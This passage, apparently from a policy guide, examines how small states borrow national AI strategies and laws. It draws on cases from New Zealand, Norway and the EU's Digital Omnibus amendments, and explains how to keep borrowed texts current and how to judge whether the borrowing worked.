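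Officials can now also use AI to borrow from foreign documents without reading them. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment disclosed in *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that its staff had used AI to review literature, consider international best practice and generate ideas, and that officials had checked the results. A chatbot asked for best practice will probably repeat whatever most published strategies contain, so officials still have to identify their own country's problems.

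### Models for small states

The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) is the model written most directly for small states. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, compiled it with Rwanda's ICT ministry for the digital arm of the Forum of Small States. Twenty-four countries contributed or commented, from Bhutan and Fiji to Denmark and Switzerland. They reported four shared difficulties: too little money, small home markets, poor access to data, and too few experts. To address these, the Playbook gives short advice on topics such as choosing priority sectors, training officials, and using existing law, followed by examples from these countries.

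The examples are the most useful part because they tie a technology to a local need. Mauritius, which depends heavily on farming, uses drones to monitor its sugar cane. Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, so its call-centre nurses use AI chatbots to help decide who needs urgent care, under a governance framework that Rwanda adapted from the World Economic Forum's. However, the governments describe their own projects favourably and mention few costs. The chapter on trust is also one-sided because, apart from Malta's school lessons on AI ethics, all its examples come from Singapore and New Zealand, which prefer guidance to new law. The EU's AI Act gets only a passing mention, in a box about Slovakia's work at the OECD.

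UNESCO offers countries a questionnaire instead of a model text. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023, covers a country's laws, society, economy, education and technology, and normally results in a country report with recommendations. The UN Development Programme offers similar "AI Landscape Assessments", according to IMDA. A borrower does better to start from its own situation. But UNESCO designed its questions to show how ready a country is to apply UNESCO's own recommendation on AI ethics, so the advice tends to be based on that document.

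### What 74 strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin's study, published in August 2026, is the fullest comparison of what governments put in their strategies. They searched 205 UN member and non-member states and found 95 with a published national AI strategy, which they defined as a document that is solely about AI and covers the whole country. They left out strategies they could not obtain or that were not in English, and analysed 74, along with three regional ones from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They read the texts to build a list of recurring elements, then reread them and marked each element as present or absent.

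| Type | Element | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Support national AI research | 71 |
| Principle | Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Goal | Build national capacity | 61 |
| Goal | Become a leader in AI | 59 |
| Principle | Respect for human dignity | Fewer than 35 |
| Principle | Diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 |
| Approach | Public consultation | Fewer than 30 |
| Approach | Legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 |
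| Goal | Human rights | 23 |
| Goal | National security | 15 |

Faveri and Bhasin use "divergence-within-convergence" to describe governments that share general language but differ on the commitments needed to put it into practice. They warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical wording without following through and loses public trust.

The low figures do not mean that more than 40 governments ignore the risks. The 23 strategies are those that make human rights a goal, and the researchers counted separately the strategies that list rights among their principles. The figure for regulation covers only an emphasis on legislation and regulatory action, while standards and certification have their own category. On national security, Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments may deal with AI in separate security strategies.

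According to one comparison of national AI strategies, research support and ethical use have become baseline expectations for any credible strategy. This is useful to a ministry that wants its document to look normal, but a count of strategies shows only what governments write. A country with one small university may gain more from training hospital staff than from a national research programme, whatever the other 71 strategies contain. The rarer elements, such as consultation and regulation, probably deserve more of a small ministry's time, because other governments disagree about them and there is no standard answer to copy.

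#### Following a regional text

African national strategies match their regional strategy most closely. Only two goals in the national documents are missing from the African Union's, and the approaches and principles overlap almost as much. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little policy capacity used the regional strategy as a blueprint. Some may have, but Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, six years before the African Union adopted one, so part of the resemblance must have another cause.

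EU members share the European Commission's aims on competitiveness, skills and regulation, but most give less attention to diversity and inclusion. The Nordic-Baltic countries, nearly all of them small states, follow their regional text least consistently. They share its commitment to ethics and democracy, but only five goals and ten approaches appear in both the regional and national texts. According to one comparison of the texts, the regional document works more as a declaration of values than as a plan, and texts this abstract give national drafters little to use. The countries may also have needed it less, since Denmark and Finland had published their own strategies by 2019.

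#### Limits of the count

Marking an element as present or absent treats one sentence on ethics as equal to a funded ethics board, and it cannot show whether a government did anything it promised. Based on the yearly totals, 46 of the 74 strategies date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, so a low count for any topic may partly reflect the strategies' age.

Language is a bigger problem for small states. Faveri and Bhasin say they excluded 11 strategies because of language, but their appendix marks 20 as written in languages other than English. Eight of the 20 come from small states, including Iceland, Slovenia and Uruguay. The appendix also lists New Zealand as still working on its strategy, though the country had published it in July 2025.

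Radu compared 25 strategies on eight dimensions and found that a minority set out explicit ambitions to lead on standards and hardware, while most defer to existing international standards. A small state therefore loses little by admitting that it will follow those standards too, even if most governments call themselves future leaders in AI.

### Words and readiness in eleven Arab countries

A government may not be able to do what its strategy promises. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026), published by the Arab Monetary Fund, compares the wording of eleven national documents with the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. Five of the eleven countries are small states: Bahrain, Kuwait, Lebanon, Oman and Qatar.

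Bendob used software to measure how prominent certain terms were in each document, giving more weight to terms that were frequent in that document and rare in the others. The main conclusion is that the countries' ethical language goes well beyond their ability to act on it. The eleven countries average 0.115 on regulation and ethics, compared with 0.17 for Europe and 0.21 for North America.

The detailed results only partly support this conclusion. Terms about digital infrastructure dominate the documents, while ethics and regulation come second at best. The study also describes regulation and ethics as the region's weakest area, but digital infrastructure scores slightly lower in its table, at 0.111. The method may understate ethics because it gives little weight to phrases that all eleven governments use.

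The less prepared a country is in an area, the more its strategy tends to emphasise it. Bendob ranked eleven countries by preparedness and by emphasis and found correlations of −0.83 for innovation, −0.80 for skills, −0.70 for infrastructure and −0.67 for regulation and ethics, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. With so few countries, one or two unusual cases could shift these figures a good deal. Concentrating on weaknesses may also be sensible, since governments plan for what they lack. Word counts cannot show whether a government follows through on its strategy. Bendob advises the less prepared countries to attach deadlines, budgets and performance indicators to the terms they use most.

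### New Zealand, from draft to publication

New Zealand's case shows how details can disappear from a strategy before it is published. On 8 July 2025, it became the last OECD member to publish a national AI strategy (RNZ, *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy*, 2025). The 19-page document confirms the OECD's AI principles as its foundation and proposes no AI law. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) had written earlier drafts, which it released in response to an official information request.

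| | April 2025 draft | May 2025 draft | Published strategy, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised around | The OECD's five policy recommendations | The same | Barriers that keep firms from using AI |
| Table of actions | With dates | With dates and responsible agencies | None |
| Measures of success | None listed | Four | None |
| Review | No date | Actions to be refreshed in 2026 | No date |
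| Rules for medical AI | Government exploring options | The same | Not mentioned |
| National security | Own passage | Own passage | No passage of its own |

The drafts borrowed more openly than the published version and committed the government to more. MBIE's April draft gave each OECD recommendation a chapter, and a table listed what the government had done, was doing and would do by 2026 or later. The May draft added the responsible agencies. For example, Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry, was to write policy by 2026 on the use of Māori cultural knowledge in AI, and the Government Chief Digital Officer was to deliver a way of checking AI in the public service.

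The May draft also proposed measuring success by AI-related research spending, business use of AI, student enrolments and the country's place in an international index of government readiness. None of these measures would have detected harm. Having a national strategy counts towards a country's score in the index, which is produced by the consultancy Oxford Insights, so publishing the document would itself have helped the score.

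The May draft of New Zealand's strategy mentioned the country's privileged access to advanced chips under an American export rule. That same month, the US government announced it would scrap the rule, and the published strategy does not mention this access.

The reason for cutting the rest is unclear. MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025) records that Cabinet considered a paper called "Enabling AI uptake across the economy", with a minute dated 30 June, about a week before the strategy was published. The published text also emphasises uptake, so ministers may just have wanted a shorter document for business readers. The action table did not need to be in the same document, but removing it left readers with far less to check.

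#### The government's reasons

The government's main argument is that New Zealand should be good at adopting AI models that others build, because building a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. MBIE cites an estimate from Microsoft, which sells AI tools, that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038. It also cites a survey in which 68 percent of small and medium-sized firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, compared with 38 percent in Australia. Inside Government's *Government launches NZ's first AI strategy* reports that Shane Reti, the minister responsible, said the country was falling behind other small, advanced economies.

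MBIE argues that laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already apply to AI and can be amended when new risks appear. It says businesses invest more when they know the rules and expect them to stay stable, and that the OECD principles call for no additional regulation. Ministers had already chosen this approach. *New Zealand releases its first AI strategy*, a note by the law firm Duncan Cotterill, traces the "light-touch and principles-based approach" to a Cabinet paper of July 2024. The OECD text probably appealed partly because it was compatible with that decision.

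#### The critics

The Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released* collected reactions from four experts. Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, objected that the strategy never mentions the Treaty of Waitangi, New Zealand's founding agreement, signed in 1840 between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. He also criticized the lack of guidance on checking whether imported systems, such as American medical AI, work for New Zealand's population.

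Karaitiana Taiuru, who advises on AI and Māori data, disagreed about the first point. He counted dozens of references to Māori, their data and their customs in the strategy and its companion documents, and thought they amounted to fair consideration. He added that other laws and agreements protect Māori rights whether or not a strategy mentions them.

Lensen and Taiuru can both be right, since Lensen was asking for the Treaty by name and Taiuru was looking at the substance. But the substance had shrunk by the published text, in which MBIE says only that Te Puni Kōkiri "is exploring ways" to support the appropriate use of cultural knowledge, and gives no date. No foreign model could have supplied this part of the strategy, because the OECD principles mention neither Māori nor the Treaty.

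The drafts strengthen Lensen's point about medical AI. In April, MBIE wrote that AI firms and their prospective buyers in the health system both saw the lack of suitable regulation as a challenge and needed certainty that products were clinically validated and safe for use in New Zealand. Officials had identified much the same problem three months before Lensen did, but the published strategy dropped it.

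In a longer article, *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, Lensen noted that the 42 pages of guidance for businesses released with the strategy are entirely voluntary, and recommended sorting AI uses by risk, as the EU does. He praised the EU for resisting pressure to delay its rules, though it has since delayed them. Collin Bjork of Massey University told the Science Media Centre that the strategy was a "nothing burger", made up largely of investments and policies already under way. Adrian Clark of the University of Canterbury called the focus on adoption sensible, but wanted more detail on ethics and jobs.

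The budget figures support Bjork's complaint. MBIE lists $213 million for tuition and training subsidies, which covers much more than AI, and $71 million for a technology platform devoted to cryogenics, superconductors and magnets.

#### After publication

The promise to refresh the actions in 2026 appeared only in the May draft, and the government does not appear to have published a refreshed list by early December 2026. Inside Government's *Govt announces $70 million AI research investment* does report new money, as much as $70 million for AI research over seven years through a new Institute for Advanced Technology. This partly answers Lensen's criticism that the strategy offered companies nothing new, although the money goes to research and the strategy emphasized adoption. Without the action table, nobody outside government can easily tell which other tasks from the drafts officials completed,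 postponed or abandoned.

### Four things to write beside every line

An official can catch these problems before publication by going through the draft and writing four things beside each commitment.

- **An owner.** This is a post whose holder will answer for the result. "The government" is too vague, and so is a committee of six ministries.
- **A budget.** This can be money or staff days, with a note of where they come from.
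- **A date.** By then an outsider should be able to see that something has changed. Estonia, for example, wants 80 percent of its people to have basic AI and data skills by 2030.
- **A local reason.** This is a fact about the country that makes the commitment worth keeping there. To check it, replace the country's name with a distant country's. If the sentence reads just as well, the drafter should find better evidence or cut the line.

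The table applies the test to five lines of New Zealand's published strategy. Notes in the entries identify where the May draft supplied something that the published text lacks.

| Line | Owner | Budget | Date | Local reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply existing law in the light of the OECD principles | None | None | Already in effect | Weak: agreement with other OECD members |
| Update laws as new risks appear | None | None | None | Some firms are unsure how current law applies |
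| Joint research with Singapore on healthy ageing | None (MBIE in the draft) | $12 million | None (start by 2026 in the draft) | An ageing population |
| Prevent commercial misuse of Māori cultural knowledge | Te Puni Kōkiri | None | None (by 2026 in the draft) | Strong: Māori concern about loss of control over their data |
| Help small firms prepare for AI | MBIE | None for this task | Under way, with no target | 68 percent of small and medium-sized firms had no plans for AI |

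Local reasons were the easiest part because New Zealand's officials knew their country, and most of the gaps are in the other three columns. If the draft's details were restored, the research with Singapore would have no gaps, and the line on Māori knowledge would lack only a budget.

The test can also turn a borrowed phrase into a commitment. For example, the draft strategy of the island of 400,000 people in the earlier threat-model example might include the line "promote safe and ethical AI in health care". That line could be replaced with: "From July 2027 the hospital's chief medical officer will test each imported diagnostic tool on 200 past cases from local patients before doctors use it, because suppliers trained these tools on foreign patients and diabetes is more common here. The hospital will set aside 15 staff days per tool." This version addresses Lensen's question about imported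 systems without requiring an AI law, and the hospital can start with a single tool.

Some lines in the draft will have no owner or budget. A principle such as respect for privacy can stay on a separate page of principles, provided that at least one commitment puts it into practice. The drafter should remove any other line without an owner until somebody accepts responsibility for it.

New Zealand's ministers might object that a strategy is also a signal, and that promising stable rules can encourage investment at no cost. Even that promise needs a date, because a company planning a five-year investment needs to know how long the rules will last. A more serious weakness is that the test favours projects that already have money and staff, so a ministry could pass it by listing last year's work. Marking each line as new or existing shows where a ministry has done this.

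The test also limits how long a strategy can be. If reporting on one commitment takes five days a year, a plan with 60 commitments takes 300 days, or 1.7 posts at the 180 working days per person assumed earlier. If a ministry had two AI officials, they would spend most of their time writing progress reports. With ten commitments, reporting would take 50 days, and the officials could spend the rest of the year carrying them out.

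## Updating the policy when the original changes

After a ministry adopts a foreign text as law, advice or strategy, the institution that wrote it will keep revising it for its own reasons, and usually nobody there has the job of telling a ministry in Montenegro or Fiji. Even careful records go out of date. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, a page from a Norwegian site that follows EU law, reproduces a government note on the AI Act that officials last updated in December 2024. The note gives August 2026 as the deadline for opening a national sandbox, but the EU has since moved the deadline to August 2027.

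Principles such as human oversight can last for years. Dates, thresholds and definitions become obsolete fastest, and copying them also saves a small ministry the most drafting.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed amending the AI Act on 19 November 2025, less than 16 months after the Act came into force. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported the same day that the strict duties on software for sorting CVs, marking exams and assessing loans would be delayed until December 2027. The European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026, as recorded in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the member governments agreed on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's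 Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

The EU gives its reasons in the regulation's opening paragraphs. The technical standards setting out how suppliers should comply were late, as were guidance and many of the national supervisory authorities. The EU concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification and put the effective start of the duties at risk. It also maintains that the changes do not reduce protection, which is hard to accept in the case of someone refused a loan by faulty software in early 2027.

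The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new dates. The table adds two changes of substance.

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes | Open by 2 August 2026 | Open by 2 August 2027 |
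| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative AI already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Apps that make fake nude images of real people, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations must ensure a sufficient level | Organisations must take measures to support it |

The ban on "nudification" responds to the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, which became widespread after the EU wrote the Act. Suppliers may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the images. For images of adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of identifiable people but not cartoons.

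National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause, and the warning also applies to countries that borrow from the AI Act. An official who heard only that Brussels had delayed the Act would have missed a new prohibition and probably also a side effect of the delay. A supplier that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Each month of delay therefore adds products that may stay outside the rules for years. A country that copies this exemption but starts the duties later than the EU will exempt even more products.

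### Norway amends a law it has not passed

When the Norwegian government published its draft AI law on 30 June 2025, it planned to bring the law into force alongside the EU's, according to Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *Norway's new AI Act*. Comments closed on 30 September, fifty days before the Commission proposed different dates, so respondents had commented on a timetable the EU was about to abandon.

On 30 October 2026 the government opened a second consultation, on the Omnibus, although parliament had still not received the original bill. Teige reports that the digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, presented the changes as a help to businesses, with simpler requirements and more room to test products. The consultation paper also notes that the EU's standards, guidance and supervision were late. The consultation changed no Norwegian rules, and the EU's rules soon changed again. Europalov's *KI-forordningen*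 lists a Commission regulation of 10 November with detailed rules for sandboxes.

The timeline counts the days from the Commission's proposal and from the day the amendment took effect. The date of the Norwegian bill is an assumption, since the government has promised only "spring 2027".

| Date | Event | Days since proposal | Days since amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus | 0 | |
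| 16 June 2026 | European Parliament approves it | 209 | |
| 27 July 2026 | It takes effect in the EU | 250 | 0 |
| 30 October 2026 | Norway opens its consultation | 345 | 95 |
| 10 November 2026 | Commission adopts the sandbox rules | 356 | 106 |
| 2 December 2026 | EU ban on nudification apps begins | 378 | 128 |
| 1 April 2027 (assumed) | Norwegian government presents its bill | 498 | 248 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties on hiring and credit software begin | 743 | 493 |

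Ninety-five days is a respectable time for a ministry to study a 41-page amendment and write a consultation paper. It could have started up to 250 days earlier, from the proposal, but it would then have consulted on a text that changed. According to Cooley, the Commission had wanted to stop requiring suppliers to register systems that they themselves judge not to be high-risk, but the Parliament and governments kept that duty in a simpler form. Reading a proposal early is useful, but copying it before it is final is risky.

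How much the lag matters depends on the rule. Norwegians lose nothing by getting the postponement late, because the duties it postpones never applied in Norway. But if the bill arrives on 1 April, the EU's ban will have applied for 120 days before the Norwegian parliament begins work on its own. Norway's criminal law still applies in the meantime, but it is probably easier to use against the person who makes a fake image than against the company that sells the app.

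No small state outside the EU appears to have enacted the Act's original dates, so none is known to have had to change them. The known imitators of the Act are larger countries. Small EU members did not have to change the dates themselves, because the Omnibus changed the law in all of them at once. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, seems to have announced the start date on its website in advance, since its notice refers to 27 July in the future tense. Norway came closest to having to change dates it had enacted. Its draft law was timed to match the EU's original schedule, and it avoided the problem largely because the law was late.

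### Sources that move faster

Security guidance can change within weeks. Australia's signals directorate issued advice on frontier AI and cyber security on 9 April 2026. It revised the advice on 30 April, recommending stronger basic protections and fewer ways in for attackers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre published updated guidance on frontier models' impact* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026) dates a further update to 13 July. Harnesses are the software built around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks as an agent.

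The second version came out 21 days after the first, and the third came out 74 days after the second. Suppose a small state starts adapting each version the day it appears and drops any unfinished adaptation when a newer version comes out.

| Days needed to adapt and approve a version | Days, out of 95, on which the borrower's text matches the latest Australian one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 + 69 = 85 |
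| 15 | 6 + 59 = 65 |
| 30 | 0 + 44 = 44 |

A ministry that needs a month for translation and sign-off would never publish the first version. Linking to the Australian page would score 95, but the ministry would then be recommending text that none of its staff had read.

Being out of date did not always matter much. Judging by the summary, the April revision recommended basic protections that agencies had urged for years, and an office still replacing unlicensed software would have lost little by missing it. The July update covered a newer subject, and a ministry that had started using AI agents had more reason to read it promptly. Officials short of time should check what a revision adds before trying to keep up with every one.

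American policy changed more abruptly. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers to report safety tests to the government for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and three days later ordered a review of what agencies had done under it. A president can issue or cancel such an order without Congress, and the reporting requirement had no statute of its own that would have kept it in force.

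A small state that copied none of the 2023 US executive order on AI could still have been affected by its repeal. If the state's law had accepted a developer's report to Washington in place of a local one, the reports would have stopped and the clause would have become useless. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework survived because it predates the order and rests on a law passed by Congress, but it can also change. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Before borrowing a text, an official can ask who is able to cancel it, and how quickly. The president revoked the order with one signature, while the EU's Omnibus required negotiation between the Parliament and the 27 governments and gave 250 days' warning.

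### Static and dynamic reference

A law that cites a foreign text by static reference adopts the text as it stood on a set date, while a dynamic reference also adopts later changes. In the earlier example of a country of three million whose banks use imported scoring software, the clause that defines a high-risk system by the EU's list could end with "as it stood on 1 June 2026" (static) or "as amended from time to time" (dynamic). If the clause has neither ending, a court or the country's general law on interpretation will determine which version applies.

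Suppose this country had gone further on 1 June 2026 and enacted the Act's bans, high-risk duties and starting dates by reference. For the last row, suppose that a separate law it passed in 2024 took a definition from the American order.

| What the source did next | Under a static reference | Under a dynamic reference |
|---|---|---|
| EU postponed the high-risk duties | They start on 2 August 2026, without the EU's standards | The date moves by itself, six days beforehand |
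| EU banned nudification apps | No ban until parliament passes one | A new ban that parliament never debated |
| EU moved AI in machinery to its separate machinery law | Machinery stays covered | Machinery drops out of most of the rules, and nothing replaces them |
| United States revoked its order | The old definition still works | The clause points to a text without force |

A country that follows the AI Act automatically can lose protections that the EU keeps through other laws, as the row on machinery shows. The EU could take machinery out of most of the Act because another EU law will impose equivalent requirements, due to apply by August 2028. A country without such a second law would lose the protection. The Omnibus also lets the Commission narrow some duties in the same way for other products through *delegated acts*, which it adopts itself unless the Parliament or the governments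 object.

A static reference, which adopts a fixed version of the ally's text, takes staff time to maintain. Somebody has to notice each change, draft an amendment and find a place for it in the parliamentary calendar. Until the amendment takes effect, companies that sell in both markets have to follow two versions, and the older one becomes hard to find.

A dynamic reference, which automatically adopts later changes to the original law, gives the borrowing state less control over its own rules. In a country whose constitution reserves lawmaking to parliament, a court could strike the clause down after companies have relied on it. People also need to be able to find a rule before the state fines them for breaking it, and few will read the EU's Official Journal.

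Northern Ireland, with about 1.9 million people, shows how following another body's updates can cause political conflict. Under the treaty that governs its trade after Brexit, listed EU laws on goods apply there as the EU amends or replaces them. Unionist politicians objected to taking rules from a body in which they have no vote. In 2023 the UK and the EU added a procedure, the Stormont Brake, that lets 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly ask the British government to block an amendment. The first attempt, over chemical labels, failed in January 2025 when the government decided that it did not meet the legal test.

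An EU amendment binds Norway only after the EEA's joint committee has accepted it, so Norway's rules do not update automatically. But the ministry sees little room for national changes to the text. Legal scholars at the University of Oslo wanted it to examine whether and when Norway may add more specific or stricter rules on how organisations use AI. A government that must copy the text should know the answer, because it can revise only its own additions without waiting for others.

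A third, intermediate technique is for the law to fix a version and let a minister substitute a later one by order, which parliament can reject within, say, 30 days. *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), from Norway's welfare agency, Nav, supports similarly open powers to issue detailed regulations as experience with the EU text grows. Such powers shift decisions from parliament to ministers, so it seems wise to limit them to dates, definitions and technical lists.

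For most small states outside the EEA, the best default is probably static reference for bans, duties and penalties, with a power to update the rest. Dynamic reference is reasonable for technical standards, which change often and rarely raise political questions. It should include a clause that keeps the last version in force if the source repeals it.

### A maintenance routine

Whichever technique a country uses, someone has to notice when the original changes. This starts with a record of what the country borrowed, listing the source's title, version and date, the passages taken, and the national clause or page where each passage ended up. New Zealand's June 2026 advice already includes the first part of this record, since it names the version of the Australian text behind it.

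The record needs an owner, which should be a named post with a named stand-in, because posts outlast ministers. Norway replaced its digital minister between August and October 2026, yet the consultation opened that autumn as the previous minister had promised. Assuming, for illustration, 20 minutes a week for each source, watching five sources for 46 weeks a year would take only about 77 hours, or ten working days.

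The official should watch drafts as well as final texts. The Omnibus was public for 250 days before it took effect, and the Commission published its draft sandbox rules 343 days before adopting them. Some law firms and databases track changes for free. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), last updated three days after the amendment took effect, shows additions in green and deletions in red, so an official can go straight to the passages the country borrowed. If the official emails the source's office to say that the country uses its text, the office may also give notice of the next revision.

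Some changes are scheduled in advance. The EU has told the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, and guidance on how suppliers should monitor their systems after sale by 2 September 2027. A country writing its own guidance on either subject in early 2027 might do better to wait a few months.

Scheduled reviews catch changes that the watcher misses, including changes in the world that no source has yet recorded. Without them, policies go out of date. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*, reported in October that Norway was about to rewrite its AI strategy from 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT. But a yearly review alone is too slow. A review on 1 June 2026 would have found the Omnibus agreed but not yet adopted, and the next would have come ten months after it took effect. The record should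 therefore also name events that trigger an immediate review, such as a formal proposal to amend the source, the adoption of an amendment, or the source's repeal.

An agency can put an expiry date on its advice. If a page is marked "Version 1.2, based on the Australian text of 30 April 2026, expires 31 October 2026", a hospital can see how old it is, and the agency has to renew it or take it down. Laws should not lapse like this, because people rely on them, but a statute can require the minister to report to parliament by a fixed date on what has changed in the original.

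When a change arrives, the official compares it with the record and the country's threat model, then writes down whether the country will follow it, wait until a stated date, or decline it, and if so why. A small state that had required banks to explain loan refusals from 2026 would have had no reason to postpone that rule when Brussels postponed its own, since a bank can explain a refusal without any European standard. The official could record that reason in one line of the log, with their post and the date beside it.

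## Judging whether the borrowing worked

An official can tell from the log whether a borrowed policy is up to date. Judging whether it worked means asking separately whether the country borrowed the text, whether anyone applies it, and whether it has reduced harm. A yes to one question is weak evidence for the others. For example, New Zealand's cyber security centre credited Australia for its June 2026 advice, but the credit line doesn't show how many agencies acted on it.

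| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What is usually available |
|---|---|---|
| Did the country borrow the text? | Drafts, officials' notes, letters to the source government | The two published texts and their dates |
| Does anyone apply it? | Case files, payroll, inspection records, decisions | The law, the name of the authority, sometimes an annual report |
| Has it reduced harm? | Harm measured before and after, and in similar countries that did not borrow | Counts of reported incidents, opinions of officials and firms |

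Most research on the spread of AI policy examines only published texts, because they are free and online, while seeing case files and payrolls takes a visit or a formal request. Examples include Faveri and Bhasin's count of what strategies contain and the survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues.

### Did the country borrow the text?

The simplest test is to measure how much wording two texts share. Here are two invented clauses:

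- Source: "Lenders shall keep system logs for at least six months."
- Possible borrower: "Banks shall keep system logs for at least two years."

*Jaccard similarity* is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Each clause has ten words. They share seven and use 13 distinct words in total, so their similarity is 7 ÷ 13 = 0.54. Comparing three-word phrases is a stricter test, because the longer a phrase is, the less likely it is that two drafters wrote it independently. Each clause contains eight such phrases and they share five, so their similarity is 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45.

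The score of 0.54 does not reflect the change a bank would care about most, having to store logs for four times as long. This scoring method can mislead in other ways too. "Lenders need not keep system logs for at least six months" scores 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 against the source, although it abolishes the duty. "Records from credit software must remain available to inspectors throughout half a year" scores zero, although it imposes nearly the same duty as the source.

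Newer software is designed to compare meanings. It turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the angle between two lists. The cosine of that angle is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) ÷ (5×5) = 0.96. This method can detect a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, but it can also give a high score to two sentences on the same topic that reach opposite conclusions.

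Human judgment is still the standard for testing software that compares bills. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) tested a trained language model on 1,091 pairs of bill sections that people had already sorted into categories, including a clear match of policy ideas, the same topic with a different idea, and boilerplate. The model matched the human ratings more closely than a program that looks for matching runs of words. An official with 40 clauses to check can apply the same categories by hand in a day or so.

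#### Why likeness is not proof

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares AI registers, the public lists in which governments describe the AI systems they use, by the forms agencies fill in for them. Das and Guha reduced 16 registers and international databases to 23 possible fields, such as the system's name, its legal basis or how to appeal, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of every pair.

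The similarity scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85, with an average of 0.53. Chile and Colombia were the most alike, which suggests neighbours copying each other, but Mexico's register was almost as close (0.83) to a database of European public-sector projects. If governments were copying whatever was current, registers that started around the same time should resemble each other more. Pairs that started within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and the rest averaged 0.504. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 18 percent of the time.

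Das and Guha conclude that similar forms alone cannot establish borrowing. Governments with the same administrative problem may choose the same fields, since any list of systems needs a name and a responsible organisation, and all 16 had both. There are also only so many ways to describe an AI system. The average of 0.53 is therefore a better baseline than zero, so a pair that scores 0.55 is unremarkable.

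Two borrowers can also resemble each other because both copied a third text. School guidance on AI in the United States offers a comparison. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Wyoming had reproduced a template from the nonprofit TeachAI word for word, and Utah and West Virginia had adapted it. Someone who compared only Utah with Wyoming might conclude that one state had copied the other.

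Memon and colleagues found 6,239 ten-word phrases shared between the documents and TeachAI's guidance. The phrases overlap, so a copied passage of 109 words counts as 100 phrases, and the total overstates the amount of copying. Counting citations would have missed much of the copying. The documents cite other states 61 times, but a state took something specific and acknowledged it in only eight cases.

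A small state's law may resemble EU law because both share wording with a third text, often an international agreement. Greenleaf, an independent scholar of privacy law, distinguishes four "Brussels effects" in *EU AI Act*, one of which is the spread of EU standards through treaties and technical standards that other countries then adopt. A small state whose law resembles the AI Act may therefore have taken the wording from a Council of Europe convention without consulting the Act. Similarity scores cannot show which route the wording took. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026), which compares the AI Act with philosophical theories, says explicitly that overlapping meaning does not reveal which way ideas travelled.

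Traces of the original text are better evidence of borrowing than a high similarity score. For example, New Zealand's action sheet on frontier AI puts Australia's "ISM" label on its control numbers, which a New Zealander writing from scratch would not have done. Drafts, travel records and the names of consultants also help. In a small administration, the quickest method is probably to phone the person who wrote the clause.

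### Does anyone apply it?

AI registers give some direct evidence of whether the borrowing worked, because a government that adopts a form still has to get its agencies to complete it. Das and Guha found that the US register had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but agencies had filled in only 55 percent of the entries on average. Singapore's register was complete but had only eight fields, and it lists technologies on offer, nearly half of them from one university. Norway's 179 records were roughly two-thirds complete. A separate European database listed 65 Norwegian systems, and the researchers could match only 48 of them to the national register, so each list probably misses systems that the other includes.

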